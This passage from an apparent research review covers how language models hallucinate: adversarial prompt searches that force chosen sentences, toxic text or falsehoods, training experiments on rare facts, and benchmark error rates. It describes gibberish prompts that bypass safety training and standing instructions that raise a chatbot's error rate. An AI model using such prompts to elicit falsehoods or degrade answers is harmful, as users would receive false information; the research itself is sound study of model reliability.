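A successful search proves that a prompt exists, since anyone can run the model on it and check. A failed search does not rule one out, because Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 tokens allows about $10^{48}$ prompts of ten tokens, and a search can try only a tiny fraction of them. The shares in the table are therefore lower bounds on the share of tested targets that are reachable. The counting argument cannot explain the failures on random tokens, because there are far more prompts than single tokens.

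*Why is prompting hard?* (2025) gives a reason to suspect that searches miss longer prompts in particular. It studies models that predict binary strings, which are simple enough to compare the theoretically best prompt with the prompts found in practice. As the length limit increased, the best prompt never became shorter and sometimes suddenly became longer, while the prompts found in practice did not always cluster around it. The paper suggests that earlier reports of short prompts working better, including that of Bhargava and colleagues, may have arisen because longer prompts were not searched thoroughly enough. This explanation is plausible, but binary strings are much simpler than language, so the results do not show how much the earlier searches missed.

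Finding a prompt that produces a chosen token also does not show that one exists for a chosen sentence. One prompt might make "03" the most likely token after a birthday question, and another might make "07" the most likely after "03-". To produce the whole date, a single prompt has to make each token in turn the most likely. Bhargava and colleagues define reachability for outputs of any length but leave experiments on longer outputs to future work.

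### Whole sentences

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for prompts that would make chat models produce 800 target texts. Each prompt was 20 tokens long and looked like gibberish to people. They tested two sizes each of LLaMA2-Chat and Vicuna. They set the temperature to zero and counted a prompt as successful if the response contained the exact target, even if the model then continued writing.

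| Source of the targets | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 66% | 71% | 40% | 30% |
| News titles | 40% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| Sentences from corporate emails | 35% | 35% | 20% | 13% |
| Toxic sentences | 81% | 77% | 55% | 42% |

The toxic sentences were the easiest to reach, although safety training is supposed to prevent such output. One possible reason is that these texts were relatively predictable to the models. Across the four sources, success was higher where the average target was more predictable, but the researchers found no clear trend among individual targets. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time for strings of random tokens.

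Longer targets were much harder to produce. For texts of up to ten tokens, the search succeeded 91% of the time with Vicuna-7B and 71% with LLaMA2-7B. For texts of more than 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% for Vicuna and 10% for LLaMA2. If every token carried the same risk of failure, LLaMA2's 71% at ten tokens would imply about 47% at 22, so the actual drop is steeper. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a gibberish prompt mainly influences the first few tokens, after which the model relies increasingly on what it has already written. The longer targets may also have come from sources whose text is harder to produce.

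Allowing prompts of 30 tokens instead of 20 raised the success rate with LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for news titles. These figures suggest that longer outputs need longer prompts, but they do not show how fast the required length grows.

The results concern the greedy reading of the elicitation claim. The models' probabilities for the targets can be used to assess the near-certainty reading. Cherepanova and Zou report the average $-\ln p$ per token, both for the prompts from the search and for a plain request to repeat the sentence. The last column below converts their averages for Wikipedia sentences into a rough probability for a ten-token sentence at $T = 1$.

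| Model and prompt | Average $-\ln p$ per token | Probability of ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, prompt from the search | 0.26 | 7% |
| Vicuna-7B, request to repeat | 0.09 | 41% |
| LLaMA2-7B, prompt from the search | 0.60 | 0.25% |
| LLaMA2-7B, request to repeat | 1.9 | 6 in a billion |

None of these figures is close to certainty. The last may be so low because LLaMA2 tends to begin with a phrase of its own before it repeats anything, which would make the sentence's first token very unlikely. For Vicuna, a plain request made the target more probable than the prompts found by the search did, so gibberish is not always the best way to elicit a sentence.

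The prompts were also fragile. Removing or replacing one token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. People are very unlikely to trigger such an output by accident, so these prompts should add almost nothing to the average hallucination rate.

After a model was trained to forget a text, the search still found prompts that produced statements from it, but less often. For 60 statements of fact from the Harry Potter books, the search succeeded 66% of the time with the original LLaMA2-7B and 36% of the time with a version that researchers had trained to forget the books.

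### False statements as targets

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) chose false statements as targets, whereas the Wikipedia sentences were presumably mostly true. They collected common-sense questions and changed the subject, predicate or object of each correct answer to make statements such as "Barry Diller founded Apple". They then ran an automated search for prompts that would elicit these statements, and people judged whether the responses matched.

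| Type of prompt | Vicuna-7B | LLaMA2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless string | 80.8% | 30.8% |
| Altered version of the question | 92.3% | 53.8% |

With LLaMA2, meaningless prompts of 10, 20 and 30 tokens succeeded 23%, 31% and 65% of the time. Each percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 26, which suggests that the test had 26 questions or a multiple of 26. If it had 26, the 31% rate represents eight successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 50%. The experiment shows that prompts that produce chosen falsehoods exist, but it is too small to estimate precisely how often a search finds them.

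Whether these outputs are hallucinations depends on the set of valid responses. A meaningless string contains no question, so it is unclear what a valid response would be. An altered question is a better test if a reader can still understand it. But some of the altered questions contained part of the false answer, such as a piece of the wrong person's name, and others were so garbled that their meaning had changed.

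Yao and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a fundamental characteristic of language models. Their theorem supports this only weakly, because it concerns a single attention block whose input vectors can take any value. Their experiments show only that two models hallucinate on some prompts.

The researchers also tried a defence in which the model declines to respond when its probabilities for the first token are spread too widely. At a threshold that rejected none of the original questions, this defence rejected 46% of the meaningless prompts and 62% of the altered questions.

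### Vectors in place of typed text

Searches succeed far more often when researchers can choose the input vectors freely. Yao and colleagues adjusted Vicuna-7B's input vectors and got it to output 99.86% of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Bhargava and colleagues reached 46% with typed prompts, although they used a different model and kept part of the text fixed.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that a single trained vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce texts of up to 1,568 tokens, and that a single vector could guide the generation of nearly 800 random tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) finds vectors that make an unchanged model write out a chosen text under greedy decoding. The paper computes accuracy by giving the model the correct preceding text before it predicts each token. A score of 100% therefore implies that greedy decoding reproduces the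 text, but with a lower score, one early error could make the rest of the output wrong.

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) uses a stricter test that lengthens the target one token at a time and requires a perfect match, whereas a 99% standard would allow 15 wrong tokens in a text of 1,568. The paper concludes that a vector may produce the text through "brittle steering", for instance by capturing most of the model's attention, without encoding the text in a form the model can use flexibly.

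These experiments make the surjectivity theorems more concrete by showing that one vector can determine a whole text. Like the theorems, however, they do not produce prompts that a user could type.

### Evidence from newer models

No known study has made a comparable measurement with typed prompts and whole sentences on models released in 2025 or 2026, or has measured how the required prompt length grows with the length of the output. *When control meets large language models* notes that $k$-$\epsilon$ controllability is hard to measure because there are so many possible texts and they have no simple structure. Recent experiments have mostly tested control over broader properties of the output.

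In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that seem unrelated to a task but change how a model answers many questions. They tested four models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One kind of coherent instruction made the largest, Qwen3.5-27B, choose option A on more than 99% of the questions in two multiple-choice tests. Gibberish made it choose A on only 57% of the questions in one of these tests.

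They also searched for instructions that would make the models answer incorrectly. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, Qwen3.5-27B is normally wrong about 5% of the time, but with such an instruction it was wrong 81% of the time. These instructions are more relevant to the hallucination rate than a prompt that produces one chosen sentence, because whoever writes a chatbot's standing instructions could use them to raise its error rate on many sincere questions. The results on harder tests are less informative. On GPQA, which has four options per question, the same model was wrong 72% of the time, but random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time.

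The instructions gave little control over some other properties. When Batorski and colleagues used them to try to make Qwen3.5-27B answer arithmetic problems with prime numbers, it did so 15% of the time, compared with 66% when they told it to directly.

Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests to ask three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given formality, from 0 to 1, and gave feedback over five turns. Without examples in the request, none of the models could cover the full range from nearly all starting points. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Larger Qwen models did better, but one with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average after a single request without examples, compared with 0.33 for random choice. These failures reflect the limits of ordinary requests, because the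 researchers had checked that some input could reach the requested values.

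## Experiments on how data and model size change the error rate

The prompt searches varied the input and left each model unchanged. To test the lower bounds for rare facts and limited memory, researchers have to vary the training instead, and they need to know which facts are in the training data. Outsiders seldom know this about a released chatbot, so many researchers train their own small models on invented facts or database entries.

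In these experiments, "more data" can mean more repetitions of the same facts, more distinct facts, or cleaner text. Repetition usually lowers the error rate on the repeated facts. Adding distinct facts, including rare ones, tends to raise a fixed-size model's error rate on the facts it has seen, but it also means fewer questions are about facts missing from the data. Cleaner text can make learning more efficient but can't supply missing facts.

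### Repeating the same facts

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained transformers with 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters on facts from a Google database. The database stores each fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as a person, "date of birth" and a date. They then gave the models a subject and a relation and asked for the object. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that pair in the training data. Each triplet appears once per epoch (one pass through the data), so the number of epochs equals the number of times a model sees each fact.

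On the smallest data set, of about 6.5 million triplets, models needed at least 20 epochs to come close to the lowest error rate for their size. Developers usually train on text for one or a few epochs. The largest and longest-trained model still gave wrong answers about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. Greedy decoding lowered this to about 1.5%, but at lower temperatures the models produced fewer of the right answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a paper.

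No model had an error rate below 50% on facts outside the training data, and very long training eventually made this rate worse. The models with the fewest errors on facts in the training data were about ten times larger than the compute-optimal size, which gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. A model of the compute-optimal size would therefore have an error rate well above 5% on such facts.

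Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, varied how often facts were repeated within a single training run. They invented 20,000 people with six facts each, including a birth date and an employer, and wrote biographies that appeared between 1 and 256 times. The biographies made up 7% of a billion-token training set, and the rest was web text. A model with about 42 million parameters rarely learned facts that it saw eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from 20% to 80% between roughly 10 and 100 exposures. The singleton rate greatly understates how many facts such a model has to guess, because it also has to guess most of those it has seen two to eight times.

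That experiment mainly tested a training method that rounds numbers to four bits to reduce computing costs. On web text, models trained this way needed about 50% more exposures to reach the same recall, though their average loss rose by only 2%. Average loss is a poor measure of how well a model knows rare facts because it depends mostly on frequent text. In a version that used only biographies, the ninth of people who appeared most often accounted for half of the tokens that state facts. Two models with nearly equal loss can therefore differ considerably in how many rare facts they know.

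*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gives another estimate of how much data a model needs to learn a text. It used OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. An algorithm kept adjusting how many paraphrases of four invented texts went into the training data so that the model would learn their content. By this estimate, paraphrases of one text must make up roughly 0.003% of the training data, so a training set would have room for only about 33,000 such texts. The estimate is unlikely to hold for natural text, because the number of paraphrases varied during training and the small model that wrote them may have made them less informative than ordinary documents.

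### Adding distinct facts

Hron and colleagues kept model size and training length the same but used ten times as many triplets, and the error rate on seen facts rose. Adding text usually lowers the loss, because ordinary text repeats grammar and common knowledge that help a model predict the rest. Most of these triplets, however, have to be memorized one by one.

A model can make more errors on facts it has seen and still hallucinate less overall. Suppose a model errs on 5% of questions about facts in its training data and 50% of other questions, and users ask equal numbers of each. Its hallucination rate is 27.5%. If training on ten times as many facts raised the error rate on seen facts to 15% but covered 80% of users' questions, the overall rate would fall to 22%. The coverage figures and the 15% are invented, but the example shows that the overall rate depends on what users ask as well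 as on the training data.

The number of facts a model can store depends mainly on its number of parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on controlled data sets and found that they can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, even after rounding each parameter to eight bits. By their estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A birthday (day and month) takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, so a model with a billion parameters could store about 235 million birthdays if it needed no memory for names or anything else.

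Later measurements support the claim that the amount a model can memorize grows in proportion to its number of parameters. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports this for models with one layer and with twelve, on sequences with no statistical structure. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that once a model is full, the total amount memorized stays constant and is divided equally among the training examples. A data set ten times as large then leaves a tenth as much memory for each example.

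If the facts are few enough, a model can learn all of them. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) measures how wide a transformer has to be to memorize every fact in a data set and so make no errors on those facts. Lack of capacity seems unlikely to explain the errors that remained in the experiment by Hron and colleagues. At two bits per parameter, their largest model could store about 3.2 billion bits, or nearly 500 for each of the 6.5 million triplets, far more than a date or a name requires. The training procedure may have limited the model more than its size did, though the experiment did not test this.

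New facts also take time to learn. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each university is. Its performance then stayed level for a long time while it developed the internal connections needed to look up a person by name. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people, so when the number of training steps is fixed, adding people leaves fewer steps for learning about any of them. Training on a small group first and then on everyone shortened the plateau and increased how much the model knew at the end.

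### Selecting and cleaning the text

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that training a model on more facts than it can store may reduce its accuracy below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more frequent than others. They used the training loss to select data with fewer facts and more even frequencies. On an annotated copy of Wikipedia, a model with 110 million parameters memorized 1.3 times as many facts about entities with this selection as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

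In this case, the model learned more facts when it was trained on less data. But a user may still ask about a fact that was removed from the training data, and a model that always answers will probably get it wrong. The method is therefore most attractive when the model can abstain or look up the removed facts.

A more common form of cleaning is to remove duplicates. *FictionalQA* (2025) reports that, in earlier studies, careful deduplication reduced verbatim memorization and often improved overall performance, while repetition helped a model recall facts up to a point. These findings are compatible if developers remove exact copies but keep different documents that state the same fact. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that the ratio of useful to useless text affects how much knowledge a model stores, and that labelling each document with its source, such as wikipedia.org, helped it store more.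 These experiments concern duplicates and useless text, so they don't establish how much removing false statements would help.

### A direct test of the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's bound by changing how often facts repeat while keeping the size of the training set fixed. They began with bigram models, which predict each entry from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

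The slope of one half is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. However, a bigram model produces a false record by joining parts of true ones, such as the cast of one film and the director of another, which differs from guessing a birthday missing from the data. The researchers therefore also fine-tuned four transformers on invented biographies, and again found more hallucination when more biographies appeared only once.

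The researchers then made the models less calibrated by repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training. When the singleton rate was about 28%, this cut the hallucination rate of T5-Small, a small Google model, by roughly 40%. The model became overconfident about the repeated facts and generated them more often, which left less probability for doubtful statements. Its accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers asked for particular facts. The method therefore helps when the prompt leaves the subject open, but it would do little for someone who asks for a particular fact, such as Kalai's birthday.

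It is also unclear whether the 40% would apply to chatbots. Most chatbots share the design of GPT-2, and in two GPT-2 models the same late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

### Model size and topic frequency

Released models are much larger than those in the experiments so far, but researchers can usually only estimate how often a fact appeared in their training data. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. They estimated how often each topic appeared in the training data from the number of scholarly works on it in OpenAlex, a public index. An automated service checked whether the references existed and had the right details, and a language model judged whether they were relevant. The two resulting scores were multiplied to give a quality score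 between 0 and 1.

For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the curve

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. The curve explains 60% of the variance. It gives these values for the most and least common topics:

| Parameters | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
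|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,600 times as many works. Even so, Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching a quality of 0.90 on the least common topic through size alone would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, but either figure is at least 20 times the size of the largest model they tested.

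Larger models are also better at giving correct references to less-cited work. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) supports this with models whose training data are known. Most models trained on the same text performed similarly on frequent facts but differed notably on rare ones.

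The improvement with size fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models invent references because they lack the capacity to store all the titles. The improvement does not prove this, because larger models also tend to differ in their training. The number of works on a topic is also ambiguous evidence, since a topic with more works has more references to learn as well as more mentions of each one.

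Smith and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kandpal and colleagues (2023), which found that models answer questions more accurately when more training documents contain the relevant entity. That correlation could have other causes. For example, questions about famous people may also be easier. Lu and Zhang's experiment is stronger evidence that repetition itself matters, because they set how often each invented person appeared without regard to the facts about that person.

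### Fine-tuning on new facts

Teaching a model missing facts after pretraining can damage its existing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on facts unknown to the base model increases hallucination. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later controlled studies that found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and investigated its cause. They asked a base model each question many times and kept only the questions it answered correctly either consistently or never. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

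Accuracy on those facts first rose to 93% as the model got used to the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the fine-tuning data contained only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. In this study, "hallucination" means a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before, so the figures exclude facts it never knew.

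To find the mechanism, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented places and the countries they belong to. Some names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", while others were random identifiers. A million name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, but a million identifiers reduced it by at most 4. With 10,000 places, forgetting increased steadily with the similarity between the model's internal vectors for the new places and those for real cities:

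| Invented place | Average similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two random parts | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one random part | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

If the model had run out of memory, identifiers should have done as much damage as names. But the test probably came nowhere near that limit. Choosing among about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so the answers for a million places take about 8 million bits, while the model can store about 3 billion at two bits per parameter. The result supports interference between similar names as the cause here, but it provides little evidence about a model whose memory is full.

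Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector $k$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. A training step that links a new subject to answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, to the extent that the two keys point in the same direction. Over many new facts, the expected damage increases with the sum of the squared overlaps between the keys.

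This explains the order of the rows in the table, but it doesn't explain the effect of scale if the measured similarities are the relevant overlaps. For a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45, the squared similarities add up to at least 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, the sum cannot exceed 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have caused more forgetting, but they caused less. The relevant overlap for identifiers is presumably much smaller than their measured similarity, perhaps because all these vectors share a common component.

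The damage is largely avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. On a real set of 15,000 instructions, the penalty reduced the drop in accuracy from 7.4 points to 1.7. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

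Zucchet and colleagues saw a more sudden loss in their small model. Within a few hundred steps of training on new people, its recall of facts about the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped it recover later but did not prevent the initial drop. They also found that the model began making confident errors about people outside its training data when it started to learn facts about the people in it. It was still less confident about the unfamiliar people, so its probabilities partly distinguished the two groups.

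Further pretraining on documents carries a similar risk. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents for 100 epochs. The model's prediction of the text kept improving before levelling off, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed. Many repetitions had helped in the experiment by Hron and colleagues, who trained their models from scratch on all the facts together. Whether repetition lowers errors thus depends on when it happens and what else the model is learning.

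### Whether the errors approach zero

The measured curves agree with the theory that errors become more common as facts become rarer. Recall rises gradually with exposure, without a sharp boundary between facts seen once and facts seen more often. The number of exposures needed depends on the model and its training. *FictionalQA* summarizes studies in which larger models memorized text after fewer repetitions, so the threshold of about eight exposures in a model with 42 million parameters should not be applied to one with hundreds of billions.

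None of these experiments shows an error rate above zero that larger models and longer training cannot reduce. In the knowledge-graph experiment, the largest model tested still had a 1.5% error rate on facts it had seen, but a larger one might do better. The curve fitted by Smith and colleagues would not reveal a quality ceiling below 1, because its formula approaches 1 by design.

More data is likely to reduce errors about facts missing from the training data only slowly. Smith and colleagues found that the frequencies of 65,026 scholarly concepts follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.23. If facts in training data had the same distribution, 100 times as much data would reduce the missing mass by a factor of only about 2.4, and lowering it from 20% to 1% would take about nine million times as much data. These estimates are only a rough guide for other facts, because the exponent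 describes concepts in a scholarly index and varied widely between broad and narrow fields.

Synthetic facts are harder than many real ones in one way, because researchers choose them independently of each other. A model can often infer a real person's native language from their place of birth, but it cannot infer an invented person's employer from anything else. Synthetic facts are easier in other ways, because the training data contain no contradictions and the test questions closely resemble the training sentences. Most of these experiments also require an answer to every question, so they measure how much a model has learned, not how well it can identify questions it will get wrong. Hron and colleagues, however, trained separate detectors to catch wrong answers, and found that larger models made fewer errors but that those errors were harder to detect.

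Tests of single facts also miss mistakes in using those facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a question that describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and asks whether he is Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. A model may choose Einstein because his name is strongly associated with the theory. Models often got such questions wrong even though they answered correctly when asked about each relevant fact separately, so storing more facts would not have been enough to prevent those errors.

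## Error rates measured in released models

Outsiders who test a released chatbot can only ask it questions and count the false answers. Error rates published over the past year range from under 1% to over 90%. Much of this spread comes from what the testers asked, whether the model could search or decline to answer, and which total they divided the errors by.

### Recall without search

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test with 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software, in October 2026. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* allows a model one attempt at each question and no tools, so the model cannot search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each response with a reference answer and labels the response correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

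Let $c$ be the percentage of questions that a model gets right, $w$ the percentage it gets wrong, and $u$ the percentage it declines or answers only in part. There are three common ways to express its errors:

- Errors among all questions, $w$. This is the hallucination rate $H_\mu$ if every test question is equally likely and both abstentions and partial answers count as valid.
- Errors among misses, $w/(w+u)$, where a miss is any question without a fully correct answer. Artificial Analysis publishes this figure under the name "hallucination rate".
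- Errors among answers, $w/(c+w)$, which leaves out the questions that the model declined or answered in part.

The company also publishes a net score, $c - w$, which lets readers work out the other figures. Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, with 68% right and a net score of 46, so it gets 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gives wrong answers to 11% of the questions it doesn't get right. Solving $w = c - 54$ and $w = 0.11(100 - c)$ gives about 59% right and 5% wrong.

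| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all questions | 22% | 5% |
| Errors among misses | 69% | 11% |
| Errors among answers | 24% | 7% |

Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest share of errors among the questions it doesn't get right, at 4%. Its net score is at most 46, because it is not among the top three. It therefore gets fewer than half the questions right and between about 2% and 4% wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 in its strongest setting and gets at most 66% right, so at most about 18% of its responses are wrong.

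GPT-6 Astra led the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, in September 2026 with a net score of 44, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It answered at most 65% of the 6,000 questions correctly, so it was wrong on at most 21%. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable because Artificial Analysis replaced many questions and removed those that had become too easy.

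Without search, leading models give false answers to between 2% and 22% of these questions. The questions are designed to be hard, and few users would ask many of them.

### Equal accuracy and unequal hallucination

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed two Google models with almost the same accuracy on the older version of the test. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 56% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 55%, but their net scores were 16 and 33. For every 100 questions, this means:

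| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 22 |
| Declined or partly answered | 4 | 23 |
| Errors among misses | 91% | 49% |
| Errors among answers | 42% | 29% |

The newer model answered no more questions correctly, but it hallucinated little more than half as often because it withheld a full answer to 19 more questions. If the two models had learned roughly the same facts, withholding those answers lost only about one right answer. Guo and Li's theorem about limited memory gives reason to expect that abstention will lose more right answers at some point, but Gemini 3 Pro's 40 wrong answers suggest that it was still far from that point.

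A model can have a low share of errors among its misses without being useful. In September 2026 the lowest figure on the older test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it presumably declined to answer almost all of them.

High figures are also easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a "hallucination rate" of 91% for this model, which was the share of false answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly. Since the model was right on 54% of the questions in the March listing, it gave false answers to about 42% of all the questions.

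Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also abstained often. On a multilingual test of facts, it was wrong on 12.1% of the questions and responded "Unsure" to 55.2%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the model's system card (the developer's report on how it tested the model). If it was right on all the others, it was wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted.

Scoring can now favour this caution. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests gave no credit for abstaining. The net score subtracts a point for each error, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models gives a weight of 10% to accuracy and 5% to the share of misses that are not errors. For a model with 60% right and 5% wrong, attempting one more question with probability $p$ of success changes the ranking score in proportion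 to

$$0.10\,p - 0.05\left(\frac{1-p}{0.40} + \frac{0.05\,p}{0.40^2}\right) \approx 0.21\,p - 0.125$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above about 0.6. Guessing someone's birthday would lower the score.

### Changes across model generations

When the older version of the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models were right only slightly more often than wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models then had a positive score. The next table follows the most accurate model on that version through 2026, with the April figures from Artificial Analysis.

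| | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Errors among misses | Best net score of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 91% | 33 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 33 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 44 |

The most accurate model made far fewer errors in September than in March. Some of the drop came from more correct answers, whose share rose by 11 points. The share of questions without a full answer also rose, from 4% to 9%. Progress was uneven, as the best net score did not change between March and April. Small differences deserve little weight, because Gemini 3 Pro's own score rose from 13 points at its release to 16 in March.

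The error rates OpenAI measures in its models have not fallen steadily either. Aigazine reported figures from the GPT-5.2 system card, based on thousands of prompts that OpenAI designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI used a grading model with web access to look for errors in the responses.

| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, as a share of all claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
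| Responses with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

Both rates rose with GPT-5.1 before falling with GPT-5.2. The rate per response is higher than the rate per claim because a response usually makes several claims. If errors were independent and all major, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put a major error in 5.8% of responses, at seven or eight claims per response. A company that advertises a hallucination rate below 1% may therefore have a model that makes a serious mistake in one response out of 17.

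These models have since been replaced, and the figures for their successor come from a different test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It measures how often a new response contains any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains when the models had little time to reason. It warns that error rates on this test are much higher than in ordinary use.

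The comparison may also exaggerate the improvement. Suppose two models each hallucinate on 5% of prompts, and their errors are unrelated. On a set of prompts that the older model got wrong, the newer model would err only 5% of the time, while the older one would probably repeat many of its mistakes. The newer model would look much better, even though both have the same overall hallucination rate. How far this applies to Astra depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from Sol or from models with similar weaknesses. The result is good evidence that Astra avoids many known errors, but it is weak evidence of how often Astra makes new ones.

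### Requests for things that do not exist

The questions in these recall tests have correct answers, but users also ask about things that do not exist, and a model then has to reject the premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that in Anthropic's test of false premises, Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

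*Refusing the Impossible* tests this with computer code. The researchers wrote 270 requests that no program can satisfy. Some named an invented software package, compiler option or protocol. Others asked for something a theorem rules out, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. For comparison, the researchers changed some of these requests slightly to make 91 tasks that a program can solve. They gave all 361 prompts to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging in size from 6.7 to 671 billion parameters.

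On the impossible requests, the models hallucinated in 54% of responses and refused in 31%. In the other 15% they gave a sound answer without refusing, such as by correcting a misspelled package name. The hallucination rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B. The definition of hallucination was strict and included responses that warned that a package might not exist but then used it in code anyway. These responses made up 19% of the hallucinations, so not counting them as hallucinations would lower the overall rate to about 44%.

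One request mentioned a deadline and asked for help loading a program's settings from a file with an npm package called dotenv-vault-lite. No package of that name exists on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, usage examples, a list of options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this prompt. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest error rate, described an invented package for cleaning user input and attributed it to Microsoft. Attackers can exploit such errors by publishing malicious code under an invented package name and waiting for people to install it.

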